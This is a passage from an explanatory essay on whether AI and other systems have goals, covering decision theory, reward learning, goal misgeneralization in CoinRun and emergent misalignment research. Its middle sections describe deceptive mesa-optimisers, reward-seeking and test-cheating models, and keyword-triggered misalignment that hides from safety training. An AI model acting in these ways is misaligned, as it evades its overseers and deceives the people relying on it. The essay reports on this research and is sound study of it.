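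At the last offer you might choose either the egg or the album minus $1, since you have no preference between them. Refusing the album at the third offer could therefore leave you with the album minus $1, and could not get you anything you prefer to the album, so you would take the album. At the second offer you would be choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again you might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave you with the egg minus $2, and could not get you anything you prefer to the egg minus $1, so you accept it and pay $1 for an egg you could have kept for nothing.

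Thornley's policy blocks this reasoning. Under it, if you have refused to pay $1 for the egg, you will not then pay $2 for it, so refusing the first offer is safe. But the policy violates a principle that Gustafsson relies on, that only the options still open should affect a choice. Thornley and Gustafsson therefore disagree about whether a rational agent may take its past refusals into account.

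Thornley's argument is stronger for artificial agents. Even if Gustafsson is right about ideal rationality, an engineer could program a machine to remember what it has turned down, and the machine would avoid these losses without having complete preferences. This policy makes the machine look more like a utility maximiser in any single run. Once it has the album, it refuses the reduced egg just as if it preferred the album. Its gap would show up only over many runs, in which it sometimes kept the egg and sometimes took the album, and an extra dollar made no difference.

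### When preferences amount to a sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning needs more than a utility for each final outcome, because rewards arrive step by step. Bowling and colleagues looked for exactly which preferences make the reward hypothesis true. They define a goal as a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories.

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give every history a utility, so the reward for a step can be the amount by which it changes that utility. But calculating this reward may require remembering the whole history. Practical systems usually use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and guaranteeing that one exists requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

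Let t·A be the history that starts with step t and continues with A. For each step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any A and B:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them, but it may not reverse it. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as an indifference between two lotteries:

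1/(1+γ) (t·A) + γ/(1+γ) B ∼ 1/(1+γ) (t·B) + γ/(1+γ) A

When γ is 1, this means that if a coin toss decides between a good day and a bad one, the agent does not care which day begins with an extra minute's wait.

Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ make the utility of a history equal to the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest:

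u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

For example, a three-step history with rewards of 2, 3 and 4 and a constant discount of 0.5 has a utility of 2 + 0.5 × (3 + 0.5 × 4) = 4.5.

The fifth axiom explains why no reward of this kind could express the goal of the engineer who wanted her arm to use the same rack by day and by night. If the arm used the left rack by day, using the left rack at night is better than using the right one, so the axiom implies that left-at-night has a higher utility than right-at-night. If the arm used the right rack by day, the same reasoning implies the opposite. No value of γ makes both true. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) first proved this limit and gave efficient algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, construct it.

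Other reasonable-looking goals violate the original four axioms. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as it can while breaking no more than one parcel a day on average. Driving slowly gives six deliveries and one breakage a day, and driving fast gives ten deliveries and two breakages, so the robot should drive slowly. Now suppose a coin toss keeps it parked half the time. Driving fast on the other days averages five deliveries and one breakage, which is within the limit, while driving slowly averages only three deliveries, so the robot should drive fast. Adding the same chance of staying parked to both options has reversed the preference, which violates Independence. Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals with constraints of this kind do not always fit their definition of a goal. A critic could equally conclude that the definition leaves out some real goals.

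The theorem shows that a reward can express a goal, but not whose goal it is, because it applies equally to the agent's preferences and its designer's. When the preferences are the designer's, she sends the agent rewards that reflect what she wants, and she may observe things that the agent cannot.

### Demski on utility without complete worlds

Abram Demski, an AI researcher, argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that a utility function over complete histories does not require an agent that can evaluate the whole world. He rejects a view he calls reductive utility, on which a utility function takes in a complete physical description of the universe and computes a number. On that view, a function that valued cups would have to find them in a list of particle positions.

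Demski prefers a framework from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns a desirability directly to events such as "the cup is in the rack". The desirability of an event p must be the average of the desirabilities of the ways it could come about, weighted by their probabilities:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

Suppose a cup in the rack is dry with probability 0.8 and wet with probability 0.2, and that a dry cup has desirability 1 and a wet cup 0.5. Then the desirability of a cup in the rack is 0.9. The agent could divide "dry" further, according to which way the handle points, but it never has to reach a complete description of the world. Such a description may not exist, since it may always be possible to add more detail.

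One of Demski's examples is an agent whose utility is 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. No program could compute this utility by reading a complete history day by day, because it would never finish reading a history without a press. But the agent can still estimate its expected utility. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on. Its expected utility starts at 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it never presses rises to 2/3, and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. After two days the figures are 4/5 and −6. The agent should press the button now if it can, since that guarantees a utility of 10.

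A reviewer of the essay replied that estimates can be just as hard to compute. For example, if the button gets pressed only when a randomly chosen computer program stops running, one can simulate any number of days, but no computer can calculate the probability that the program ever stops. The reviewer also objected that the framework does not specify what language the events are expressed in or how the agent should revise its desirabilities. Demski later acknowledged that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration, since one can define utilities over events without allowing uncomputable utilities.

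This flexibility is a problem for anyone who thinks choices determine goals. Bolker proved a representation theorem for this framework, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that differ on which of two events is more likely. The same preferences can also fit desirabilities that differ by more than scale and zero point. If an agent's beliefs and desires consist only of its preferences, there may be no fact about which description is correct.

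### The intentional stance and the triviality objection

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended treating goals as descriptions. It is usually easier to predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win and working out what a sensible player would do than by studying its circuits or code. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that if we can use it to predict a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs and desires, whether or not we can find a separate object inside it that corresponds to each one.

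The obvious objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Every machine, even a broken robot that never moves, maximises the function that assigns 1 to its actual lifetime history and 0 to every other history. The arm that carried its cup in circles also becomes consistent if "in the rack after a trip to the shelf" counts as a different outcome from "in the rack from the start".

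Gustafsson recognises that if there were no limit on how finely we could divide outcomes, any sequence of choices would be compatible with the requirements of rationality. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same when rationality requires indifference between them. This preserves the money-pump argument, but it requires a view about which differences an agent may rationally care about. We cannot derive that view from the agent's choices, because whether those choices are consistent depends on it.

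Dennett instead argued that the intentional stance is worth taking only when it gives us predictions that we could not easily get otherwise. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is predicts nothing that we could not already predict from its being a heavy piece of furniture. By this standard the heap has no goal, because we can't write down its utility function until we know what it does, whereas we can use three numbers for the rack, the counter and a broken cup to predict what the arm will do with movements it has never tried. The same test applies to the utilities that researchers fit to the answers of language models.

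This is a good reply, but it makes having a goal a matter of degree, and it does not always pick out one goal. If the rack has always stood to the left of the sink, "the cup is in the rack" and "the cup is to the left of the sink" fit the arm's past behaviour equally well. The two goals would predict different behaviour if the rack were moved to the right of the sink, but until then the arm's past choices don't settle which goal it has.

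### Structure without content or origin

The theorems constrain how preferences fit together but not what they are about. If we reverse every preference of an agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the new preferences satisfy them too. A robot arm that most prefers cups to be broken can be as consistent as one that most prefers them to be in the rack. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can also be consistent, and its utility function gives every outcome the same number. Money pumps may give an agent a reason to remove a cycle from its preferences, but they don't determine which preference it should change. The axioms also don't require an agent to keep the same preferences tomorrow.

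The theorems also don't specify how an agent came to have its preferences. Suppose one arm plans its movements using a photograph of the rack, and another looks up each movement in an enormous table copied from the first arm's behaviour. Their choices are identical, so the same utility function describes them both. An engineer can change where the first arm puts cups by swapping the photograph, but to change the second arm she would have to rewrite its table. She can't tell from the utility function which of these to do, so she needs to know what mechanism produces the choices. In a trained system, that means finding out what mechanism the training produced.

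## Goals as products of training and selection

A trained system can have a goal that nobody wrote down. An engineer chooses the training objective but does not write the mechanism that training produces, and often cannot interpret it. On this view, the system's goal depends on which mechanism training happened to strengthen.

### One step of training by reward

Suppose a robot arm has no photograph and no planner. It has only a policy, a rule that turns a camera picture into a probability for each movement, and the rule depends on adjustable numbers called weights. After each movement the arm gets a reward. REINFORCE, the simplest of the policy-gradient methods, then changes the weights:

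w ← w + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in situation s, R is the reward, α is a step size, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make action a more likely. A positive reward makes the arm more likely to repeat the action in a similar situation.

Suppose the arm can move a cup left or right, and its policy uses two signals. The rack signal is 1 when the camera shows the rack on the left and −1 when it shows the rack on the right. The constant signal is always 1. The policy multiplies each signal by its weight and adds the results to get z. The probability of moving left is p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Both weights start at 0, so p starts at 0.5.

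During training the rack is always on the left. The arm happens to move left, the cup lands in the rack, and R is 1. For this policy, the gradient for each weight is (1 − p) times its signal, so both gradients are 0.5. With a step size of 1, both weights become 0.5, z becomes 1, and p rises to 0.73.

The update strengthened both signals because both were active when the arm moved left. If the engineer now puts the rack on the right, z is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and the arm moves the cup to the wrong side half the time. If the constant signal had been 2 instead of 1, the reward would still have been correct, but the signal's weight would have grown to 1. With the rack on the right, z would be −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, and the arm would move the cup away from the rack with a probability of 0.82.

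The reward R appears in the program that updates the arm's weights. The arm does not receive R as a signal, and nothing in its policy represents it. If the engineer switches that program off, the arm keeps moving cups without any reward.

### Whether a trained agent pursues reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that training by reward will not usually produce a reward optimiser, which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, a robot might learn to put rubbish in a bin because its trainer presses a reward button each time it does so. The presses strengthen the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, its training still hasn't strengthened any computation that aims at the button. The robot can also predict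 that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of binning rubbish.

Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but those agents need not want reward, because reward always comes with other things. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one in the maze, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it. Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner objects that the theorems' conditions do not hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

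A capable system might still come to pursue reward, for reasons that Turner partly concedes. The essay's argument covers only policy-gradient methods that learn no model of the world. A planner that searches for actions with the highest predicted reward does target reward, just as the V-JEPA arm's planner targets the distance to its photograph. Turner also allows that training on many different tasks could favour a computation aimed at reward, because training on either mazes or sonnets would strengthen it, while only training on mazes would strengthen a skill at mazes.

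The case for reward-seeking is stronger for language models, which learn from text before they learn from reward. Turner had not analysed such systems. A language model has already processed many descriptions of tests, graders and rewards, so a computation that works out what the grader will accept may exist before the first update from reward. This would be like a third signal in the arm's policy, active whenever the trainer is about to approve. The rack signal and the constant signal can each misdirect the arm when the furniture moves, but the approval signal never would, so varied training would keep strengthening it. Whether this happens is an empirical question. A model that cheats on a programming test gets a higher score, but it may have learned a habit of passing tests without aiming at the score itself.

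### Learned optimisers

The arm's policy is only a weighted sum, but training might instead produce a mechanism that searches through possible plans. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) works out what would follow. The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are not optimisers either, since training optimised them but they do no searching of their own.

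Engineers deliberately built the V-JEPA arm as an optimiser, and its goal is a file they can replace. In a learned optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, training produces both the search and the objective that guides it. Engineers may not know that the network performs a search, or where in the network its objective is.

Training scores the system only on its outputs, so it cannot distinguish between objectives that lead to the same outputs. If every door in a training maze is red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, they would go to different places. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose learned goal is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well until it finds that the soil in a potted plant is a quicker source. Another robot wants as little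 stuff as possible to exist. It cleans well only because it wrongly believes that dirt ceases to exist once inside the cleaner, and it would stop behaving well if it learned otherwise.

They expect such stand-ins to be common because they save computation. People care directly about food, company and avoiding pain. If they cared only about spreading their genes, a child who stubbed its toe would have to work out that toe injuries slightly lower its chances of having children twenty years later. Because humans evolved to dislike pain, the child doesn't need to do that calculation.

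Human evolution shows that a selection process can produce optimisers with goals of their own, but the comparison with training supports little more. Hubinger and colleagues call it an "evocative analogy" that they do not expect to survive close scrutiny, and they say that the conditions under which training produces an optimiser are very poorly understood. They also acknowledge assuming, without proof, that a system which searches will have a coherent objective. Experimenters have demonstrated learned goals most clearly in simpler agents, without needing to find a search process inside them.

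### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, describes an agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels of the video game CoinRun. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which was always next to the end wall in training, and no reward for anything else. When the coin was in random places instead, the agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged monsters competently, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level.

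"Get to the wall" and "go right" both fit that behaviour, so the experimenters made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and went through it every time. The network also had a critic, a part that predicts future reward and is used in training to improve the part that acts. The critic predicted the most reward just before the wall, and its prediction did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. The acting part therefore moved the agent past the place that the critic rated highest. Neither part tracked the coin, and it is hard to say which of them held the agent's goal.

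In a variant with keys and chests, the agent came to treat a means as an end. It earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Marklund and colleagues traced this kind of mistake to a badly designed reward, but here the reward was correct.

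How badly the CoinRun agent failed depends on what it is compared with. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent therefore got most of its coins by happening to run into them.

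Varied training largely corrects the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced it, and Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. But a trainer must first suspect that the agent might confuse coins with the ends of levels before she thinks to move the coins. Armstrong and colleagues tried to remove this requirement with a proprietary algorithm that examines unlabelled test levels and proposes two rewards, both consistent with the training data. A person then picks the right one from a pair of pictures. After that single choice and some further training, their agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, which is better but far from perfect.

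### Pretraining, constitutions and personas

Companies train language models in two stages, rather than on a single reward like the coin. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing by many kinds of people, including nurses, swindlers and novelists. Predicting a passage well requires some information about what kind of person wrote it, so the model becomes able to continue text in many characters' voices. In post-training, the developer trains the model to answer as one character, a helpful assistant, first on example conversations and then by reinforcement learning. The rewards come from human ratings, programs that check answers, or another model's judgements.

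Some developers describe what the assistant should be like in a document, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using a written principle, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

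A constitution that says "be honest" affects a model through training; the words alone do not give the model that goal. Training strengthens whatever produced the answers that scored well, which might be a disposition to report what the model's own information supports or a knack for sounding candid. The two produce different answers only when the grader cannot tell a candid tone from the truth, which is also when the score is least informative.

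According to the persona selection hypothesis, post-training mostly picks out and refines a character that pretraining already made available. If this is right, training a model to have one trait should also give it other traits that go with it in human writing. For example, training a model to be careless about patients' health might also make it callous about money. An accidental discovery in 2025 gave researchers a way to test this prediction.

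### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved language model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. Most of it disappeared when they presented the flawed code as material for a security course. The code hardly differed between the two versions, so the cause seems to be what the examples implied about the intentions of whoever wrote it.

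Nadaf looked for a persona inside one 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful training. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, differences in the model's internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. These differences formed a similar pattern in four unrelated domains, including code. Nadaf then removed that pattern throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no such effect. Adding the persona pattern to the original model, with no harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

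This is good evidence that something resembling a persona can mediate the effect, though the evidence is incomplete. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson, so the procedure may have blocked learning in general rather than only keeping that lesson from generalizing. The model had already been through post-training, so the pattern may not have come from pretraining. When Nadaf fine-tuned this model on code, the educational version produced at least as many misaligned answers as the insecure one, contrary to what Betley and colleagues had found.

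Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models and found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened internal features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those connected with safety and being an assistant. Amplifying a single feature in a well-behaved model made up to 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. Training on human-written documents did not reliably have this effect, but training on questions and answers derived from the same documents did. This difference is expected under the persona hypothesis, because a model can learn to continue a villain's diary without learning to answer users as a villain.

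In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation. They took 822 questions that a model could answer in a harmful way and measured how close each was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to the closer questions. The average correlation over 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The scores were averaged over groups of up to 20 questions, which tends to make a correlation look stronger. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

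If fine-tuning had switched the model to an evil character, the harm should not fade as questions get further from the training data. Li and colleagues found that it does not fade when a prompt tells a model to be evil. They also found that the internal direction linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code was almost unrelated to the one in the same model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

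The two accounts are partly compatible. A shared persona pattern could underlie the change, and distance from the training data could determine how strongly each question activates it. But Li and colleagues' comparison of code with medical advice is difficult to reconcile with the idea that a single evil character explains every case. Neither account requires the fine-tuned model to have harm as a terminal goal. The experiments do show that training on a narrow task can alter many dispositions that nobody meant to change. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a possible explanation, that models learn the broad change because the training procedure can find it more easily than the narrow one. Similarly, the arm learned to go left faster than it learned to follow the rack when the constant signal was the larger of the two.

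Ordinary tests can miss such changes. *Knowingly Wrong* also describes models that are misaligned only when certain keywords or contexts are present. Further training on harmless data made them look safe on general questions, but they still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original harmful examples.

### Where rewards come from

Explaining a learned goal by reward training means assuming a reward. Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that the theory of reinforcement learning takes the reward signal as given. Textbook diagrams draw a critic in the agent's environment that sends it a number at each step. This critic supplies the reward, unlike the one in CoinRun, which predicted it. In an animal, the critic is part of the nervous system, so the reward signal that follows a meal comes from the animal's own brain rather than from the food. The theory's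 "agent" is therefore only the part of the animal that learns, and its environment includes the rest of the brain.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto proposed that evolution selects the reward function itself, and they imitated this process with a computer search. The search tries many reward functions. For each one, a simulated agent spends a lifetime learning to maximise that reward, and a separate fitness function scores the whole lifetime. The best reward function r* is the one whose learners do best by fitness:

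r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)], where h is the life of an agent that learns from r

The expectation is over the environments in which the agent might find itself. The agent never receives F, only r.

Suppose a simulated animal has to drink before it can eat, and its fitness is the number of meals it eats in its life. If only meals bring reward, the animal gets no reward for its first drink and may die before it learns to connect water with food. A small reward for drinking when thirsty gets it to its first meal sooner, but if that reward is too large, the animal will stay at the water. A search for the best reward settles on the size that leads to the most meals. The animal then drinks for the sake of drinking, although drinking doesn't count toward its fitness. According to Langosco and colleagues, Singh and his co-authors noted that agents with limited experience or computing power often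 do better on the true objective when they learn from a substitute for it.

Francis Heylighen gives a similar account of living things in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. An animal that spits out poisonous berries because they taste bitter avoids being killed by them, and so avoids being eliminated by natural selection. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, Heylighen calls taste a "vicarious selector" because it stops bad actions before they do damage. He traces all such selectors to the organism's need to keep itself alive.

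Heylighen concludes that language models, which do not maintain themselves, have no goals of their own. In his view, they absorb human values from text as they absorb facts, and they take their goals from users' prompts. Emergent misalignment complicates the claim about prompts, because the misaligned models recommended crimes without being asked to. Heylighen could answer that a disposition to say terrible things is not a drive towards anything, though whether a drive requires a living body is a separate dispute.

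As with Sloman's robot, the thirsty animal's chain of goals ends in a cause rather than a further goal. The animal drinks because its reward system reinforces drinking, and it has that system because animals with different reward systems left fewer descendants. A language model's chain leads back to a reward that a company chose, and so to the company's goal in choosing it, which the model may not share.

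### Learning and ownership

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that a history of learning can make behaviour the system's own, as well as giving the system a goal. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar when a tone sounds. Some state of its brain already indicates the tone, and the food strengthens the link between that state and pressing. The link forms because the state indicates the tone and pressing then brings food, so the state's meaning and the purpose of pressing both help explain why the rat now presses. If an engineer soldered the same link into a device, her reasons would explain the behaviour, not the device's. Dretske thought that an animal's own reasons don't explain its instinctive behaviour either, because instincts form over the history of the species rather than during the animal's life.

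The philosopher Patrick Butlin applied this idea to machines in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). He argued that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, since an image classifier also learns to respond selectively to its inputs. Reinforcement learning strengthens an action based on its consequences, including the situations it creates for later actions, so the trained system exploits the effects of its outputs over a whole episode. Butlin concluded that systems trained this way are agents with goals, and that classifiers, which only learn to give a better answer to each separate input, are not.

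Dretske's account conflicts with the brute-fact view, on which two robots with the same mechanism have the same goal whatever their histories. Suppose a disk fault writes a trained arm's exact weights into a new arm. The two arms will behave identically, and an engineer could predict or redirect them in the same way. On Dretske's account, however, only the trained arm has reasons of its own. Deliberate copying is a harder case for him, because developers routinely copy one set of trained weights onto thousands of machines. Perhaps each copy inherits the history, but then whether a machine has its own reasons depends on the origin of its mechanism, not on anything that machine went through.

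An agent's training history and its behaviour can also suggest different goals. Training rewarded the CoinRun agent for touching the coin, and reinforced running right only because that led to the coin. An account based on why training reinforced the behaviour therefore seems to imply that the agent's goal is the coin and that it is failing badly. Its behaviour at the permeable wall suggests instead that its goal is to go right and that it is succeeding. A defender of the historical account could say that reaching the coin is the behaviour's function and going right is the agent's goal, but she would then need something besides history to distinguish the two.

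Even a complete history of how an agent acquired a goal would not show that the goal is worth pursuing. The history may supply a standard of success, by which we can call the agent's run past the coin a malfunction, but this standard only reflects what the training happened to favour. The same is true of the goals people inherit. A woman who learns that she craves sugar because sweet fruit kept her ancestors alive still has to decide whether to satisfy the craving.

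## Goals as dependent on feeling or bodily need

On one view of terminal goals, a robot arm that places a cup in a rack is not pursuing a goal of its own, because nothing matters to the arm. Someone who craves sugar feels the craving and finds it unpleasant to go without. The arm seems to feel nothing when it drops the cup. Its planner computes a larger distance between the current scene and a photograph of the cup in the rack, then starts another search.

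On this view, an agent that pursues something for its own sake must care whether it happens, and it can care only if outcomes can be good or bad for it. A dog meets this condition because it feels pain and will die if it doesn't eat. The arm's planner has no feelings, and it will run just as well tomorrow whether or not the cup breaks today. The photograph therefore specifies the arm's destination, but only the engineer cares whether the arm reaches it. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, applies the same intuition to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which does not seem to "really care" or to have "skin in the game".

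Defenders of the brute-fact view will reject the first step and agree with Sloman that wanting something is just planning for it and weighing it against other motives. Their opponents need an argument that wanting involves more than this.

### McShea on logic and wanting

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, offers such an argument in *Machine wanting* (2013). It has four steps:

- Wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, not ideas or propositions.
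- Therefore no chain of pure logic can end in a want, a preference or a care.
- Therefore a machine that works by pure logic will never want, prefer or care about anything.
- Wants drive deliberate human behaviour. Nothing will drive the machine's behaviour in that way, so it will not be motivated or goal-directed.

In *Teleology*, a Duke University web page about purpose in nature, McShea imagines a purely logical being walking through the woods when a bear charges. The being works out that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but does nothing, because none of these facts implies that it should care. The example illustrates Hume's claim that reason alone cannot motivate action, and McShea compares reason to a screwdriver.

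The third step is weaker than it looks because beliefs are physical states too. "It will rain" is a proposition, but a woman's belief that it will rain is a state of her brain, and a brain state cannot be the conclusion of a logical argument. Nobody infers from this that logic machines cannot store conclusions. A computer is a physical device, and running a program on it causes physical states, which might include whatever state a want turns out to be. McShea says that thoughts cause wants without implying them, as when imagining a crying baby evokes sympathy. McShea's argument, like Hume's, holds for a machine that has only facts and rules of inference, but the arm also has a target.

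McShea's own account of goals also does not require feeling. He proposes that every goal-directed thing moves inside a larger field that directs it. A homing torpedo, for example, moves within the sound spreading from a ship, and that sound guides it from many starting points and steers it back whenever it strays. He suggests that human wants are fields of some kind in the brain. When a man on his way to post a letter stops to pick up a newspaper, takes a phone call and drives around a closed road, the want keeps bringing him back to his errand. McShea says that he is speculating, and in a 2016 talk, *The hierarchical organization of goal directedness in thought and action*, he called his strategy for finding such fields in the brain "quite vague".

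McShea also concedes that the containing field can be virtual, so an ordinary computer might simulate behaviour driven by wants, although he suspects that physical containment works better and may require new hardware. The robot arm arguably has a virtual field already. The distance its planner minimises has a value wherever the cup is, and the search leads back towards the rack from most places. Since McShea counts the torpedo as goal-directed, he cannot easily deny that the arm is. His argument supports the claim that goals need something besides inference, which proponents of the brute-fact view also accept, but it doesn't show that an agent must feel whatever else is needed.

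### Spock and Kai

In the LessWrong post *Spock's Dirty Little Secret*, pjeby gives a popular version of the argument. pjeby argues that logic can check an idea but cannot determine which ideas are worth checking. That requires some notion of what is useful, which "for humans at least" only emotion can supply. pjeby therefore considers Spock, the logical officer in *Star Trek*, a misleading picture of life without emotion, and offers a better one in Kai, an undead assassin from another science-fiction series who wants nothing and has no opinions. Kai will sleep in his freezer or go on a killing spree if asked, and will describe the likely consequences of either.

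Kai illustrates having no ends of one's own, but his case gives weak support to the claim that "without emotions, we couldn't reason at all". He still predicts consequences and carries out other people's plans, much as the arm does with whatever photograph the engineer loads. One commenter similarly objected that people with damage to the emotional centres of the brain get little done but can still tell truth from falsehood. The post also drops its qualification about humans when it concludes that nobody can have a purpose without an emotion. Its "emotions" are quick tags of good and bad that need not be conscious, so a programmer could give a machine such tags without giving it any feelings.

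### Damasio's patients and the gambling task

The post takes its tags from Antonio Damasio, who calls them somatic markers. He hypothesizes that when someone considers an option, an emotional signal learned from past outcomes marks it as good or bad. The signal usually comes from the body, though the brain can sometimes imitate it. The person may not notice the signal.

Damasio's main evidence comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. His colleague Antoine Bechara describes patients who kept most of their intellectual abilities but could no longer plan a working day or choose suitable friends, and whose decisions lost them money and social standing. The group designed the Iowa Gambling Task to measure this problem in the laboratory. A player borrows $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time,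 from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty.

| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues reported the best-known result in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). They stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they knew, and they measured sweating, as skin conductance, in the five seconds before each choice. Healthy players began to sweat before risky choices and to prefer the good decks while they still could not say which decks were good. On average they had a hunch by about card 50 and a clear understanding by about card 80. According to India Environment Portal's *The best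 guide*, a news summary, seven of the ten healthy players reached that understanding, and the other three still chose well. The patients never sweated in anticipation and kept choosing badly, including several who had worked out which decks were bad.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, challenged the claim that healthy players choose well before they know why. They ran the game with two groups of 20 healthy people. One group answered the original open-ended questions, and the other rated each deck and estimated its average result. Players given the detailed questions showed useful knowledge much earlier than the original method had suggested. This knowledge could explain their choices without a hidden bodily signal. But Maia and McClelland did not measure sweating or test patients, so they could not show that the knowledge came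 before the signal.

Neither group played especially well. In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that players took an average of 58.6 of their 100 cards from the good decks under the original questions and 63.55 under the detailed ones. A good card gains $25 on average and a bad card loses $25, so these players could expect to win about $430 and $678, compared with $2,500 from the good decks alone. They also took deck B far more often than deck A (27 cards to 14.4 under the original questions). Both decks lose the same amount on average, but nine in ten deck B cards carry no penalty. Chiu and colleagues conclude that frequent gains attracted the players, and that the data support neither emotional foresight nor explicit knowledge as the explanation.

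*The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) replies to Maia and McClelland that the hypothesis concerns whether an emotional signal is present, not when knowledge arrives. Its best evidence is still the patients who knew the right strategy and did not follow it. But these patients may instead have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay, since decks A and B look better at first. Bechara and colleagues answer that many such patients do very well on a card-sorting test that requires the same kind of switch, and that the signal to stop is itself emotional. The second answer comes close to making the hypothesis untestable, because any mechanism that corrects a bad habit would then count as emotion. A recent review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, also finds the evidence overwhelmingly against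 an important role for bodily responses in producing emotions, and criticises Damasio for proposing that decisions rely on those responses.

Even if the patients' emotional loss and poor choices always occur together, good choices may not need emotion. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, points out that two capacities can rely on a common mechanism without either needing the other, as a fridge and a radio can share a power supply. Sloman adds that "emotions are needed for intelligence" is trivial if "emotion" covers every preference, since nobody can choose without preferences. If the word means states in which one part of the mind disrupts another, he thinks the claim is false, because such states often interfere with sensible decisions. Bechara and colleagues themselves report that on certain tasks these patients decide better than healthy people.

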